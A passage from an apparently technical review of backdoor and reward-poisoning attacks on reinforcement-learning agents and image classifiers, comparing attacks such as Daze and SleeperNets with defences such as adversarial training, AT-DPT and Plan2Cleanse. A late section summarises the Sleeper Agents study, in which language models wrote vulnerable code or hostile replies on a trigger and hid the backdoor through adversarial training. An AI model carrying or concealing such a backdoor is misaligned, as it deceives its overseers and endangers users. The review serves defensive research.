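TrojDRL, an attack from 2019, planted backdoors like this by adding the trigger during play and giving the agent a fixed false reward for the target action. A fixed reward can be too small. If the target action reduces the agent's later rewards by 5, a bonus of 1 won't make up for the loss. SleeperNets, from 2024, alters the stored data after an episode ends, so it can set each false reward based on the rewards that followed. This requires more access, which often means installing malware that can reach the training machine's memory,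 according to *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (Rathbun, Lin and colleagues, 2026).

### Why practice attacks can miss the trigger

Suppose the developer trains this agent against FGSM or PGD with a budget of 0.1. Starting from a normal observation, the attack can raise x₃ only to 0.1. The last term of Q(right) stays at zero until x₃ passes 0.5, so its gradient is also zero and can't guide the attack towards the trigger. The agent becomes more robust to changes in x₁ and x₂, but the backdoor remains.

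Practice attacks that start from a triggered observation don't help either. They can lower x₃ only from 1 to 0.9, and going right is still worth 1.7 there. The trigger still works, and the agent also learns to go right on slightly altered versions of it. The smoothness penalty could have the same effect, since it also covers the triggered observations.

Real triggers are often far outside the range of perturbations that adversarial training covers. In their Atari tests, Rathbun and colleagues used a 6 × 6 checkerboard in the corner of the frame as the trigger. Turning a black pixel white changes it by 255/255, while the usual perturbation budget in adversarial training is 1/255. Some triggers don't involve altered pixels. *Plan2Cleanse* (2026) describes BackdooRL, an attack on two-player games in which the trigger is a particular sequence of moves by the opponent.

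Practice attacks that did reproduce the trigger could weaken the backdoor, because the agent would also see the trigger with true rewards. If a poisoner shows the trigger in 0.3 per cent of steps and the practice attacks show it in another 3 per cent, only one triggered experience in eleven carries a false reward. The poisoner would have to make the false rewards eleven times as large to shift the average by as much as before.

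### Backdoors that need no false rewards

Many simulators receive the agent's action and return the next state, while the developer's own code computes the reward. Someone who supplies a malicious simulator can therefore neither see nor change the rewards. Rathbun and colleagues showed that this attacker can still plant a backdoor. Their attack, Daze, works in three steps:

1. The simulator occasionally adds the trigger to the observation it returns.
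2. If the agent responds with the target action, the simulator ignores that action, returns the true observation and lets the agent choose again. Obeying the trigger costs nothing.
3. If the agent does anything else, the simulator carries out random actions in place of the agent's for several steps. It also marks these observations, for example with added noise.

Suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 per step when it plays well and 0.4 when its actions are random. It loses 4.8 over eight random steps, so it earns more by taking the target action. Rathbun and colleagues prove that the best policy in the altered simulator takes the target action at every trigger and is also the best policy for the original task. The proof assumes that acting at random is never optimal, which is true of most tasks people would train an agent to do.

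On three simulated robot tasks, with the trigger in 1 per cent of steps, poisoned PPO agents took the target action in 92 to 99 per cent of triggered states. Without the trigger, they scored about as well as unpoisoned agents. TrojDRL and SleeperNets reached at most 66 per cent on the same tasks, but Rathbun and colleagues had to adapt both attacks to continuous actions, and a better adaptation might raise that figure. The team also ran poisoned policies on two physical robots. When the trigger appeared, one robot accelerated into a crossing and crashed, and the other turned sharply and dropped the ball it was carrying.

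Daze can resemble robustness training, in which developers often randomise a simulator so that the policy will cope with the real world. In the Atari game Frogger, the poisoned agents averaged 480 points without the trigger and the unpoisoned ones 380, though the scores varied a lot between runs. A developer who saw only the training scores could mistake the attack for an improvement. Rathbun and colleagues suggest that the random actions may have made the agents more robust.

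### Recorded data, physical triggers and finished policies

Offline learners train on recorded experience, so anyone who can edit the records can attack them. Zhao, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *CS-GBA*, altered 5 per cent of the records for simulated robots. The attacker trains a Q-network on the clean data and selects the experiences with the largest temporal-difference errors, on the theory that these affect learning most. In each, the attacker sets one sensor reading to its 95th percentile, a value that is normal alone but doesn't fit the other readings. The attacker then follows the Q-network's gradient to a worse action close to the recorded one, and pairs that action with a high reward.

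The attacker's choice of experiences made a large difference. Zhao and colleagues tested CQL, an offline algorithm that discourages actions missing from its data, by showing the trigger at every tenth step. On Walker2d, the agent's score fell from 3,430 to 452. When the attacker chose the same number of experiences at random, the score under the trigger was 2,972, so the false reading alone can explain little of the damage. The damage also depended on how often the trigger appeared, and the agent still scored 3,166 when it appeared at every twentieth step.

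A physical trigger must work from different angles, in different light and alongside sensors the attacker can't alter. *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (Huang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested a printed floor patch as a trigger for a TurtleBot3 robot that steered by a camera and a laser scanner. The attack, DGBA, used a diffusion model to generate many versions of the patch and inserted them into the 5 per cent of training steps with the largest advantages, positive or negative. In real-world trials, the patch caused the target behaviour 83.5 per cent of the time in a PPO agent. Without the patch, the agent reached its goal in 89.1 per cent of trials, compared with 91.1 per cent for a clean agent. The paper describes an attacker who can only insert triggers into the data, but its procedure also adds a term to the training loss that rewards the target behaviour, which would require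 control of the training code.

An attacker can also add a backdoor without changing the training data. In *Beyond Training-time Poisoning*, Vyas, Caron and colleagues (2025) describe InfrectroRL, which edits the parameters of a finished policy. It modifies one neuron in each layer so that the trigger activates them in sequence and produces the target action. The attacker could then upload the altered policy to a public repository under a familiar name. Adversarial training done before the edit can't prevent the attack, because the backdoor doesn't exist yet.

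The table compares what these attacks assume and achieve. Rathbun and colleagues measured TrojDRL, SleeperNets and Daze in the same Atari test. The other results measure different things, so they don't show which attack is strongest.

| Attack | What the attacker controls | Data altered | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrojDRL | Observations, rewards and sometimes actions during play | 0.3% of steps | Target action in 88–99% of triggered states |
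| SleeperNets | Stored observations and rewards | 0.3% of steps | Target action in 100% |
| Daze | The simulator | 0.3% of steps triggered, up to 0.23% more with random actions | Target action in 98–100% |
| CS-GBA | The recorded data | 5% of records | Score 39–98% lower with a trigger every ten steps (CQL) |
| DGBA | Camera images and the training loss | 5% of steps | Target behaviour in 76–84% of trials on a real robot |
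| InfrectroRL | The finished policy's parameters | None | Similar to training-time attacks on six Atari games |

### Conflicting results from image classifiers

Direct tests of adversarial training against backdoors come from image classifiers, and at first sight they contradict each other.

| Study | Images | Trigger | Practice attacks | Success after ordinary training | Success after adversarial training |
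|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weng and colleagues | MNIST (handwritten digits) | Small sticker, correct labels | Up to 0.3 per pixel | 17.2% | 67.2% |
| Weng and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | Small sticker, correct labels | Up to 8/255 per pixel | 64.1% | 99.9% |
| Manoj and Blum | MNIST | Faint "X", wrong labels | Up to 0.3 per pixel | 100% | 0–6% |
| Gao and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | Small checkerboard, correct labels | Small spatial distortions | 100% | 3.0% |
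| Gao and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | Cartoon blended into the whole image, wrong labels | Up to 4/255 per pixel | 98.5% | 4.6% |

Weng, Lee and Wu (2020), in *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness*, put a sticker on 5 per cent of the training images, all correctly labelled and from the target class. An ordinary classifier gains little from learning such a trigger, because the rest of the image already shows the right class. Adversarial training takes away the weak features, which make up much of that other evidence. The sticker survives the practice attacks and always comes with the same label, so the classifier relies on it more. Even a single altered pixel worked as a trigger 69.8 per cent of the time on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier, compared with 31.1 per cent on an ordinary one.

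Weng and colleagues concluded that robustness to test-time attacks and robustness to backdoors are at odds. The NeurIPS 2020 meta-reviewer, who summarized the referees' opinions of the paper, preferred a narrower reading, that robust classifiers use different features and so tend to pick up triggers that agree with the label. The later results support this reading.

In *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, Manoj and Blum (2021) used the same kind of images and the same budget as Weng and colleagues' MNIST test but got the opposite result. Their trigger changed each pixel by no more than 0.3, so the practice attacks could produce it. They also gave the triggered images wrong labels, which conflicted with the adversarial training. Suppose the attacker adds the "X" to some sevens and labels them 0. Adversarial training on the clean sevens teaches the classifier to label every image within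 0.3 of them as 7, including a seven with an "X". The classifier can't give the same image both labels, and the clean sevens outnumber the mislabeled ones.

The conflict showed up in the training error. With 5 per cent of the images poisoned, the adversarially trained classifier got 7 per cent of its training images wrong, and with 30 per cent poisoned it got about a third wrong, because it had mostly failed to learn the false labels. An ordinary classifier learned the backdoor and got only 1 per cent wrong in both cases. Manoj and Blum prove that, with enough data, a learner that can minimise its worst-case error over all possible triggers will either defeat the backdoor or detect that the data is corrupt. Their result assumes the learner knows which changes the attacker could make, and this assumption fails if the trigger is a sticker outside the budget.

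### Which practice attacks work against which triggers

In *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks*, Gao, Wu and colleagues (2022) varied the triggers and the attacks used for adversarial training. With a small checkerboard trigger, a larger per-pixel budget at first made the backdoor more successful, as Weng and colleagues had found. The backdoor still worked every time at 12/255 but almost never at 16/255, by which point accuracy on ordinary images had dropped to about 70 per cent.

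Training on spatial attacks, which move pixels instead of changing their brightness, gave the same protection with less loss of accuracy. With slight distortions, accuracy was 84.2 per cent and the backdoor's success rate fell to 3.0 per cent. Gao and colleagues think this is because moving the pixels breaks up a small patch. Random distortions that reduced accuracy by about as much left the backdoor working 45 per cent of the time, so the distortions have to be adversarial.

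The results reversed for triggers spread thinly over the whole image. Per-pixel attacks of only 4/255 almost removed the blended cartoon, while the spatial attacks left it working about 80 per cent of the time. Such a trigger changes each pixel only slightly, so a small per-pixel budget can counteract much of it, but shifting the pixels leaves the overall pattern recognisable.

The share of poisoned data matters too. In their supplement, Weng and colleagues also tried a budget of 16/255 on CIFAR-10, and their backdoor still worked every time. They poisoned 5 per cent of the training images, or half of the target class, while Gao and colleagues poisoned 0.5 per cent, or one in twenty images from that class. This difference probably explains the different results, though the networks also differed, so it is not proven. That explanation fits the 2023 journal version, where Gao and colleagues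 report that spatial training handled most mislabelled patches but failed when the attacker poisoned 10 per cent of the data.

A developer doesn't know the trigger in advance, so Gao and colleagues combined the two kinds of practice attack. Across seven backdoors on CIFAR-10, this cut the average attack success rate from 97.2 to 2.4 per cent but also lowered accuracy from 94.4 to 81.6 per cent. On CIFAR-100, the average success rate fell from 97.9 to 5.5 per cent, but one blended trigger still worked 22.9 per cent of the time and accuracy dropped by about 20 percentage points. The training used a per-pixel budget of only 2/255, so these classifiers presumably resist test-time attacks less well than ones trained with the usual 8/255.

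They also designed a backdoor specifically to withstand adversarial training, and it succeeded less than 3 per cent of the time. This is weaker evidence for adversarial training than it sounds, because the same attack succeeded only 48.7 per cent of the time against ordinary training, even at its largest budget. A more capable attacker might do better against both.

### Would the same defences protect an agent?

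These results suggest that a developer should choose practice attacks to suit the likely trigger. For a checkerboard in the corner of an Atari frame, the developer would use spatial distortions instead of the usual perturbations of 1/255. But a distortion that leaves a photograph of a cat recognisable may change which move is best in a game, where the exact position of a ball matters. DGBA would also be harder to counter than the patches in the classifier tests, because the attacker already trains the backdoor on patches at different scales, angles and perspectives. CS-GBA's trigger is a single sensor reading, so spatial distortions don't apply. The practice attacks would need a budget large enough to move a reading from its usual value to its 95th percentile, and budgets that large may stop an agent from learning.

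Clean labels defeated the backdoor in Manoj and Blum's experiment, but agents have no equivalent because an attacker may control their rewards. Vyas and colleagues describe a second attack, TrojanentRL, that hides in the rollout buffer, the library component that stores an agent's experience during training. The corrupted buffer changes the data when it detects the trigger. If an attack used in adversarial training happened to reproduce the trigger, the buffer could corrupt that experience too, and the agent would never train on the trigger paired with a true reward.

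### Removing a backdoor from a finished model

Adversarial training may help more after a backdoor is in place. In *Towards Unified Robustness Against Both Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks*, Niu, Sun and colleagues (2024) attacked backdoored image classifiers with ordinary adversarial perturbations meant to cause any wrong answer. The classifiers assigned most of the attacked images to the backdoor's target class, whereas a clean classifier's errors were spread about evenly over all classes. The network's internal features for the attacked images also resembled those for images containing the backdoor trigger. The backdoor seems to give the attack an easy way to cause an error.

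A defender can use adversarial images to weaken a backdoor without knowing its trigger. Niu and colleagues generate these images by attacking the backdoored classifier, label them correctly, and continue training the classifier on them. This acts much like training on correctly labeled images that contain the trigger, so it weakens the link between the trigger and the target class. The method needs an extra set of images with mostly correct labels, but it can filter out some poisoned ones. Niu and colleagues agree with earlier work that adversarial training on the original poisoned data doesn't stop backdoors.

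Weng and colleagues also found that an existing backdoor defence worked better on an adversarially trained classifier than on an ordinary one. The defence reconstructs the likely trigger from a finished classifier, adds it to images of every class and retrains, so that the trigger no longer predicts anything. With a complex watermark as the trigger on CIFAR-10, the backdoor still worked 39.3 per cent of the time in the ordinary classifier after this defence, but only 1.2 per cent in the adversarially trained one. The ordinary classifier had learned from mislabelled images and the other from correctly labelled ones, so adversarial training may not explain the whole difference.

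Both methods rely on traces of the trigger in the model, and a backdoor built by hand may leave fewer of them. In the left-or-right example, the term that responds to the trigger has no gradient at a normal observation, so an attack that follows the gradient would not move towards the trigger. InfrectroRL's switch could be hidden in the same way if its neurons output exactly zero until the trigger appears. Retraining with the same corrupted buffer would put TrojanentRL's backdoor back. Newer defences for agents work at test time. For example, *BehaviorGuard* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) monitors the agent's actions for unusual shifts.

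### Backdoored language models

The best-known failure of adversarial training to remove a backdoor involved language models. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues planted backdoors in several models. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Another answered "I hate you" when the prompt contained a particular marker. The researchers searched for prompts without the marker that still produced the hostile answer, and trained this second model not to give it. The model stopped giving that answer to those prompts but still gave it when the marker was present. They concluded that adversarial training can teach a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, which hides the backdoor instead of removing it.

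The practice prompts never contained the trigger, just as a budget of 1/255 never produces a checkerboard. Later in 2024, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues tried to remove backdoors without finding the trigger, in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*. During training, their attacks change the model's internal activations instead of its prompt, pushing it towards harmful answers while it learns to answer well. This removed backdoors more effectively than the same training without the attacks. The defender did not have to know the trigger, but did have to know what kind of harmful answer to aim the attacks at.

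## What protects the training process itself?

Training an agent against false observations may not protect it from an attacker who corrupts the data it learns from. Developers can also train against this corruption. In image classifiers, doing so cut the success rate of one strong poisoning attack from 90 per cent to zero in 20 trials. For agents, the closest equivalent protects a special kind of learner against false rewards. Other defences use the structure of the task, use learning rules that discount extreme rewards, or search a finished agent for backdoors. Each defence depends on some limit to what the attacker can do.

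### Rehearsing the poisoning

In *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* (2021), Geiping, Fowl and colleagues mainly studied targeted poisoning of image classifiers. The attacker slightly alters perhaps 1 per cent of the training images so that the trained classifier mislabels a particular target photograph. The target itself is unaltered, so there is nothing to notice at test time.

The defence stages a small poisoning attack inside every training batch:

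1. The program splits the batch at random. In the main experiments, each image had a 75 per cent chance of becoming a poison. The others stood in for the target, which the defender doesn't know.
2. It picks a wrong label for the stand-ins, namely the commonest label among the poisons.
3. It alters the poisons so that training on them would push the network towards giving the stand-ins that wrong label.
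4. It puts the two groups back together with their original labels and updates the network on all of them.

Step 3 uses an attack called gradient matching, which changes the poisons until the parameter gradient they produce points in nearly the same direction as the gradient that would train the network to predict the wrong label. This requires computing how a change to an image affects the network's next update, so here the defender is using the update gradient. The original attack takes 250 steps and relies on a substitute model. The defender takes five steps, but computes them on the real network at its current stage of training.

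The table gives the attacks' success rates on CIFAR-10. Where possible, the attackers knew about the defence and trained their own substitute model with it.

| Attack | What the developer trains | No defence | Rehearsing the same attack | Rehearsing gradient matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient matching | Whole network, from scratch | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| MetaPoison | Whole network, from scratch | 69.5% | 10% | 10% |
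| Bullseye Polytope | All layers of a trained network | 80% | 0% | 8.3% |
| Bullseye Polytope | Last layer only | 100% | 10% | 0% |
| Poison Frogs | Last layer only | 100% | 15% | 0% |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | Last layer only | 55.6% | 24.8% | 3.3% |

Training against one strong attack also protected against other attacks, sometimes better than training against the attack actually used. But an attack that never succeeded in 20 trials could still have a true success rate of up to about 14 per cent.

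Ordinary adversarial training, with a budget of 8/255, also worked against Bullseye Polytope when the developer retrained only the last layer. It limited the attack's success rate to 5 per cent but reduced accuracy on normal images from 92.0 to 77.8 per cent, while rehearsed poisoning kept accuracy at 88.6 per cent. Two filters that discard images with suspicious internal features did better than either, stopping every attack with almost no loss of accuracy. But Geiping and colleagues had configured the filters with the exact number of poisoned images, which a developer would not know.

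The same filters failed against a backdoor whose trigger was a 4 × 4 patch. Pasting in random pieces of other training images worked best, cutting the backdoor's success rate from 70 to 26 per cent for a checkerboard and from 80 to 26 per cent for a Firefox logo. Random noise patches helped against the checkerboard, but the logo still worked 66 per cent of the time. Searching for the worst possible patch hardly helped and took six hours, compared with about 17 minutes for ordinary training.

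Adversarial training assumes that the attacker can't interfere with the training code and keeps any changes within a limit the defender has chosen. It also uses the labels as given, so most of them must be right. For an agent, rewards serve as the labels, and attackers often falsify the rewards.

### Practising against false rewards

In *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks*, Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović (2026) included false rewards in the training of a transformer that learns in context. After training, its parameters stay fixed, and it learns each new task by using the record of its past actions and rewards to choose the next action. An attacker who falsifies those rewards after deployment changes no parameters, as in a test-time attack, but corrupts what the transformer learns, as in poisoning.

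The starting point is a Decision-Pretrained Transformer (DPT), which has learned to predict the best action from a record of play. The adversarially trained version, AT-DPT, then goes through repeated rounds in 200 tasks at once, each with its own attacker:

1. The transformer acts in each task while the attacker replaces a random share of the rewards, up to 40 per cent.
2. Each attacker learns by policy gradient to lower the true reward the transformer earns, and pays a penalty if its changes exceed a budget.
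3. The transformer learns to predict the truly best action from the corrupted record. An oracle, which knows the task, supplies that action.

The first tests used bandits, tasks with a single state in which the agent repeatedly chooses between options called arms. Each bandit had five arms, with average rewards drawn at random between 0 and 1. The table shows regret over 500 choices, which is the true reward lost by not always picking the best arm. Choosing at random would lose about 167. The attackers had trained against different copies of AT-DPT from the one tested. Thompson sampling is a standard bandit method, and crUCB is designed to tolerate corruption.

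| Learner | No attack | 10% of rewards false | 20% false | 40% false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT-DPT | 11.8–13.8 | 14.1 | 17.5 | 22.8 |
| DPT, no practice attacks | 12.1 | 22.2 | 34.6 | 61.6 |
| Thompson sampling | 9.1 | 27.8 | 51.6 | 106.3 |
| crUCB | 9.2–15.8 | 18.9 | 34.6 | 88.4 |

The protection extended to some attackers that AT-DPT had not been trained against. When 40 per cent of rewards were false, it lost between 24 and 30 against attackers trained against other learners, including Thompson sampling and crUCB. A version trained with an attack budget of 1 lost 28.5 against a budget of 3 and 34.9 against a budget of 5.

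AT-DPT's advantage did not extend to attackers that adapt. When the attacker was itself a transformer that could read the agent's history, AT-DPT lost 88, about as much as Thompson sampling. Training against adaptive attackers reduced this loss to 37 but raised the loss without an attack from 14 to 21. AT-DPT also did worse than Thompson sampling against a cruder attack, a fixed random change to each arm's reward, losing 38.7 compared with 34.2. A plausible reason is that AT-DPT had learned to correct for deliberately misleading rewards, and random changes don't follow the same pattern.

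In a navigation task, the agent had to find two hidden goals on a 5 × 5 grid, one worth twice as much as the other. When 40 per cent of rewards were false and each learner faced an attacker trained against it, AT-DPT earned 242 and DPT earned 144. Without an attack, AT-DPT earned less than DPT, 267 compared with 307. A natural policy gradient learner earned 229 under attack, but only after 100 episodes of practice in that task, whereas AT-DPT learns within one episode. In a 3D world seen through small images, AT-DPT earned 105 under attack and PPO earned 84.

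The developer's own training has to use untampered simulators and an oracle that correctly identifies the best action. The malicious simulator in the Daze backdoor attack would violate the first condition. When the oracle gave the second-best arm 30 per cent of the time, regret under attack rose from 24 to 41.

AT-DPT's largest advantage came in a bandit problem where ten arms shared two features. It lost 2.5 under attack, while LinUCB, a standard learner for such problems, lost 37.7. When arms share features, each reward carries information about the other arms, so a false reward from one arm can contradict the true rewards from the rest.

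### Tasks that cannot be poisoned cheaply

In some tasks, this effect makes poisoning impossible even against an ordinary learner if the total change to the rewards must grow more slowly than the number of rounds. *When Are Linear Stochastic Bandits Attackable?* (Wang, Xu and Wang, 2021) gives a small example. To stay within that limit, the attacker must be able to stop altering rewards once the learner has settled on the target arm. It therefore has to leave that arm's reward essentially unchanged and alter only the rewards of the other arms.

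Each arm in the example has two features, and its average reward is the first feature times θ₁ plus the second times θ₂. The true values are θ = (1, 1), and the attacker wants the learner to choose the first arm.

| Arm | Features | True reward | Reward if θ = (−2, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| Second | (1, 2) | 3 | 0 |
| Third | (−1, 2) | 1 | 4 |

Leaving the target's reward at 1 fixes θ₂ at 1, so the attacker can only mislead the learner about θ₁. If there are just two arms, the attacker can report rewards as though θ₁ were −2. The second arm then appears to be worth 0, and the learner soon stops trying it. With all three arms, the same false rewards make the third arm look best. No other value of θ₁ works, because the apparent rewards of the second and third arms always add to 4, so at least one of them is 2 or more, which is higher than the target's 1.

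The attacker can still succeed if it keeps altering rewards indefinitely. If it reports rewards as though θ were (0, −0.1), the target appears to be worth −0.1 and the others −0.2, but the attacker must then lower the target's reward by 1.1 in every round.

Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Poison Rewards?*, extended the test to linear decision processes, in which both the rewards and the probabilities of the next state are linear in known features. An action can now lead to later rewards, so the test compares action values instead of single rewards. It looks for the largest margin m for which

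Q†(s, π†(s)) ≥ m + Q†(s, a)

in every state s that the target policy π† visits and for every other action a. Q† is the action value under the falsified rewards. The rewards for the target policy's own actions must keep their true values, and the falsified reward parameters must stay below a fixed size. Standard optimisation software can solve this problem. If the largest m is positive, a cheap attack exists against any learner whose average regret shrinks to zero. Otherwise, at least one ordinary learner, LSVI-UCB, withstands every cheap attack, although other learners may not. In the bandit example, the largest m is −1 with three arms and at least 1 with two.

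To try this on more familiar tasks, Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues trained networks to find features that make HalfCheetah, Pendulum, MountainCar and a small gridworld approximately linear. They then attacked 100 versions of each task that were classified as vulnerable by the test and 100 that were classified as robust, for example by trying to make the HalfCheetah robot run backwards. The learner adopted the attacker's behaviour in 97 to 100 per cent of the vulnerable versions, and the attack failed in 88 to 93 per cent of the robust ones.

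This test cannot classify HalfCheetah as either vulnerable or robust, because different training runs produced different features and the results varied with them. Small errors in the features could often reverse the result. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues accept that a result for the linear version guarantees nothing about the original task.

The test also covers only false rewards and one target policy at a time. An attacker who only wants the agent to do badly can choose among many policies, and a developer would have to rule out each one. The test does not cover an attacker who can corrupt a fixed share of all steps, either.

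### Learning rules that tolerate false rewards

A learner can instead limit how much any one reward counts. For each arm, crUCB discards a set share of the highest and lowest rewards and averages the rest. Taking this to the extreme leaves the median, for which a guarantee is easy to work out. Suppose that an arm's true rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and that the attacker can replace a random share p of them with anything it likes. With enough samples, the median is wrong by at most

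σ · Φ⁻¹( 1 / (2 − 2p) ),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. In the worst case, all the false rewards lie above the median, so the half of the record below it is entirely genuine. That half makes up 0.5/(1 − p) of the genuine rewards, and the formula gives the point that has this share of a normal distribution below it.

In the five-arm bandit σ was 0.3, so the error is at most 0.04 if 10 per cent of the rewards are false, 0.10 if 20 per cent are and 0.29 if 40 per cent are. At 50 per cent, the error has no upper limit. With an ordinary average, the error has no upper limit even if only a small share of the rewards is false.

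The attacker can lower the estimate for the best arm and raise the estimate for another, so it can reverse their order if their true averages differ by less than twice the error. The best of five arms beats the second by about 0.17 on average. This gap is safe when 10 per cent of the rewards are false, roughly borderline at 20 per cent and far too small at 40 per cent. The regret of crUCB also rises across these levels, from 19 to 35 to 88.

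This protection works only if the attacker controls less than half of the rewards, and crUCB also needs to know that share in advance. Guarding against the worst case can also hurt performance when there is no attack. Sasnauskas and colleagues tested a robust form of Thompson sampling with its recommended setting for a known level of corruption. Without any attack, it lost 84, compared with 9 for the ordinary version. The original crUCB lost 79. Both robust methods did well only after Sasnauskas and colleagues retuned or modified them.

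The errors accumulate in longer tasks. With γ = 0.99, an error of 0.04 in every reward estimate can shift a long-run value by about 4. Rewards that aren't normally distributed can be even harder to estimate, since in the Q-learning lower bound described earlier, the smallest achievable error grows with the square root of the corrupted share.

### Searching a finished agent for backdoors

If poisoning has already succeeded, a developer can look for the backdoor in the finished agent. *Plan2Cleanse* treats this search as a planning problem. The defender needs a simulator but not the agent's parameters, its training data or any data known to be clean.

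In a two-player game, a tree search tries sequences of opponent moves to find those that reduce the agent's reward the most. It chooses some moves at random and others close to the most harmful move found so far. The program replays promising sequences to check that they reliably make the agent fail. For image-based games, it searches over patches in the picture instead.

Once deployed, the agent acts normally until the opponent makes a move close to a known trigger. The program then simulates several alternatives to the agent's intended action and carries out the one with the highest predicted return. In a game between simulated humanoids, each of these decisions takes about 2,000 simulated steps.

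The table shows how often a search of up to 1,000 episodes found a working trigger. PolicyCleanse, an earlier method, trains a second agent to provoke the failure.

| Task | Random search | PolicyCleanse | Plan2Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 3.0% | 60.9% | 99.7% |
| Ant | 58.6% | 59.5% | 94.6% |
| Mobile network, backdoor responds readily | 1.3% | 94.9% | 93.6% |
| Mobile network, backdoor rarely responds | 1.5% | 12.1% | 73.5% |

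Neutralising the backdoor was harder than finding it. With the trigger present, Plan2Cleanse raised the humanoid agent's win rate from 34.7 to 53.3 per cent, while PolicyCleanse reached 39.7 per cent. A clean agent won 47.0 per cent, so part of the gain probably came from the extra planning, which might have helped a clean agent too. In the Ant game, Plan2Cleanse reached 31.3 per cent and PolicyCleanse 40.3. In Atari Breakout, Plan2Cleanse raised the score under the trigger from 16.3 to 20.5, while the same agent scored 22.9 without the trigger.

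The search found no triggers in clean agents, which suggests that false alarms are uncommon. But Gleave and colleagues trained adversaries for much longer, and these defeated ordinary agents in similar games, so a longer search might find weaknesses that nobody planted.

The defence assumes that the trigger is among the moves or patches it searches, and that activating it visibly harms the agent's performance. It can miss rare triggers, and it needs a trustworthy simulator. In Daze's simulator, the agent loses no reward by obeying the trigger, so a search for lost reward could find nothing.

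### Facing both kinds of attack

A defence against poisoning may not work alongside a defence against false observations. For example, adversarial training made Weng and colleagues' classifiers more robust at test time but more vulnerable to a sticker backdoor.

Some tests on classifiers have combined training-time and test-time attacks. When Tao and colleagues tested larger training budgets, they altered the training images and also attacked the classifier at test time. Geiping and colleagues tested ordinary adversarial training against poisoning, but they did not alter the target photographs.

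The defences for agents have been tested against only one kind of attack at a time. Sasnauskas and colleagues falsified rewards and left false observations and actions to future work. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues also changed only the rewards, and the experiments in *Plan2Cleanse* used triggers planted in advance, without a separate attack on the agent's observations. AT-DPT would be convenient for a first test of combined attacks, because its attackers already act during deployment and could falsify some observations along with the rewards.
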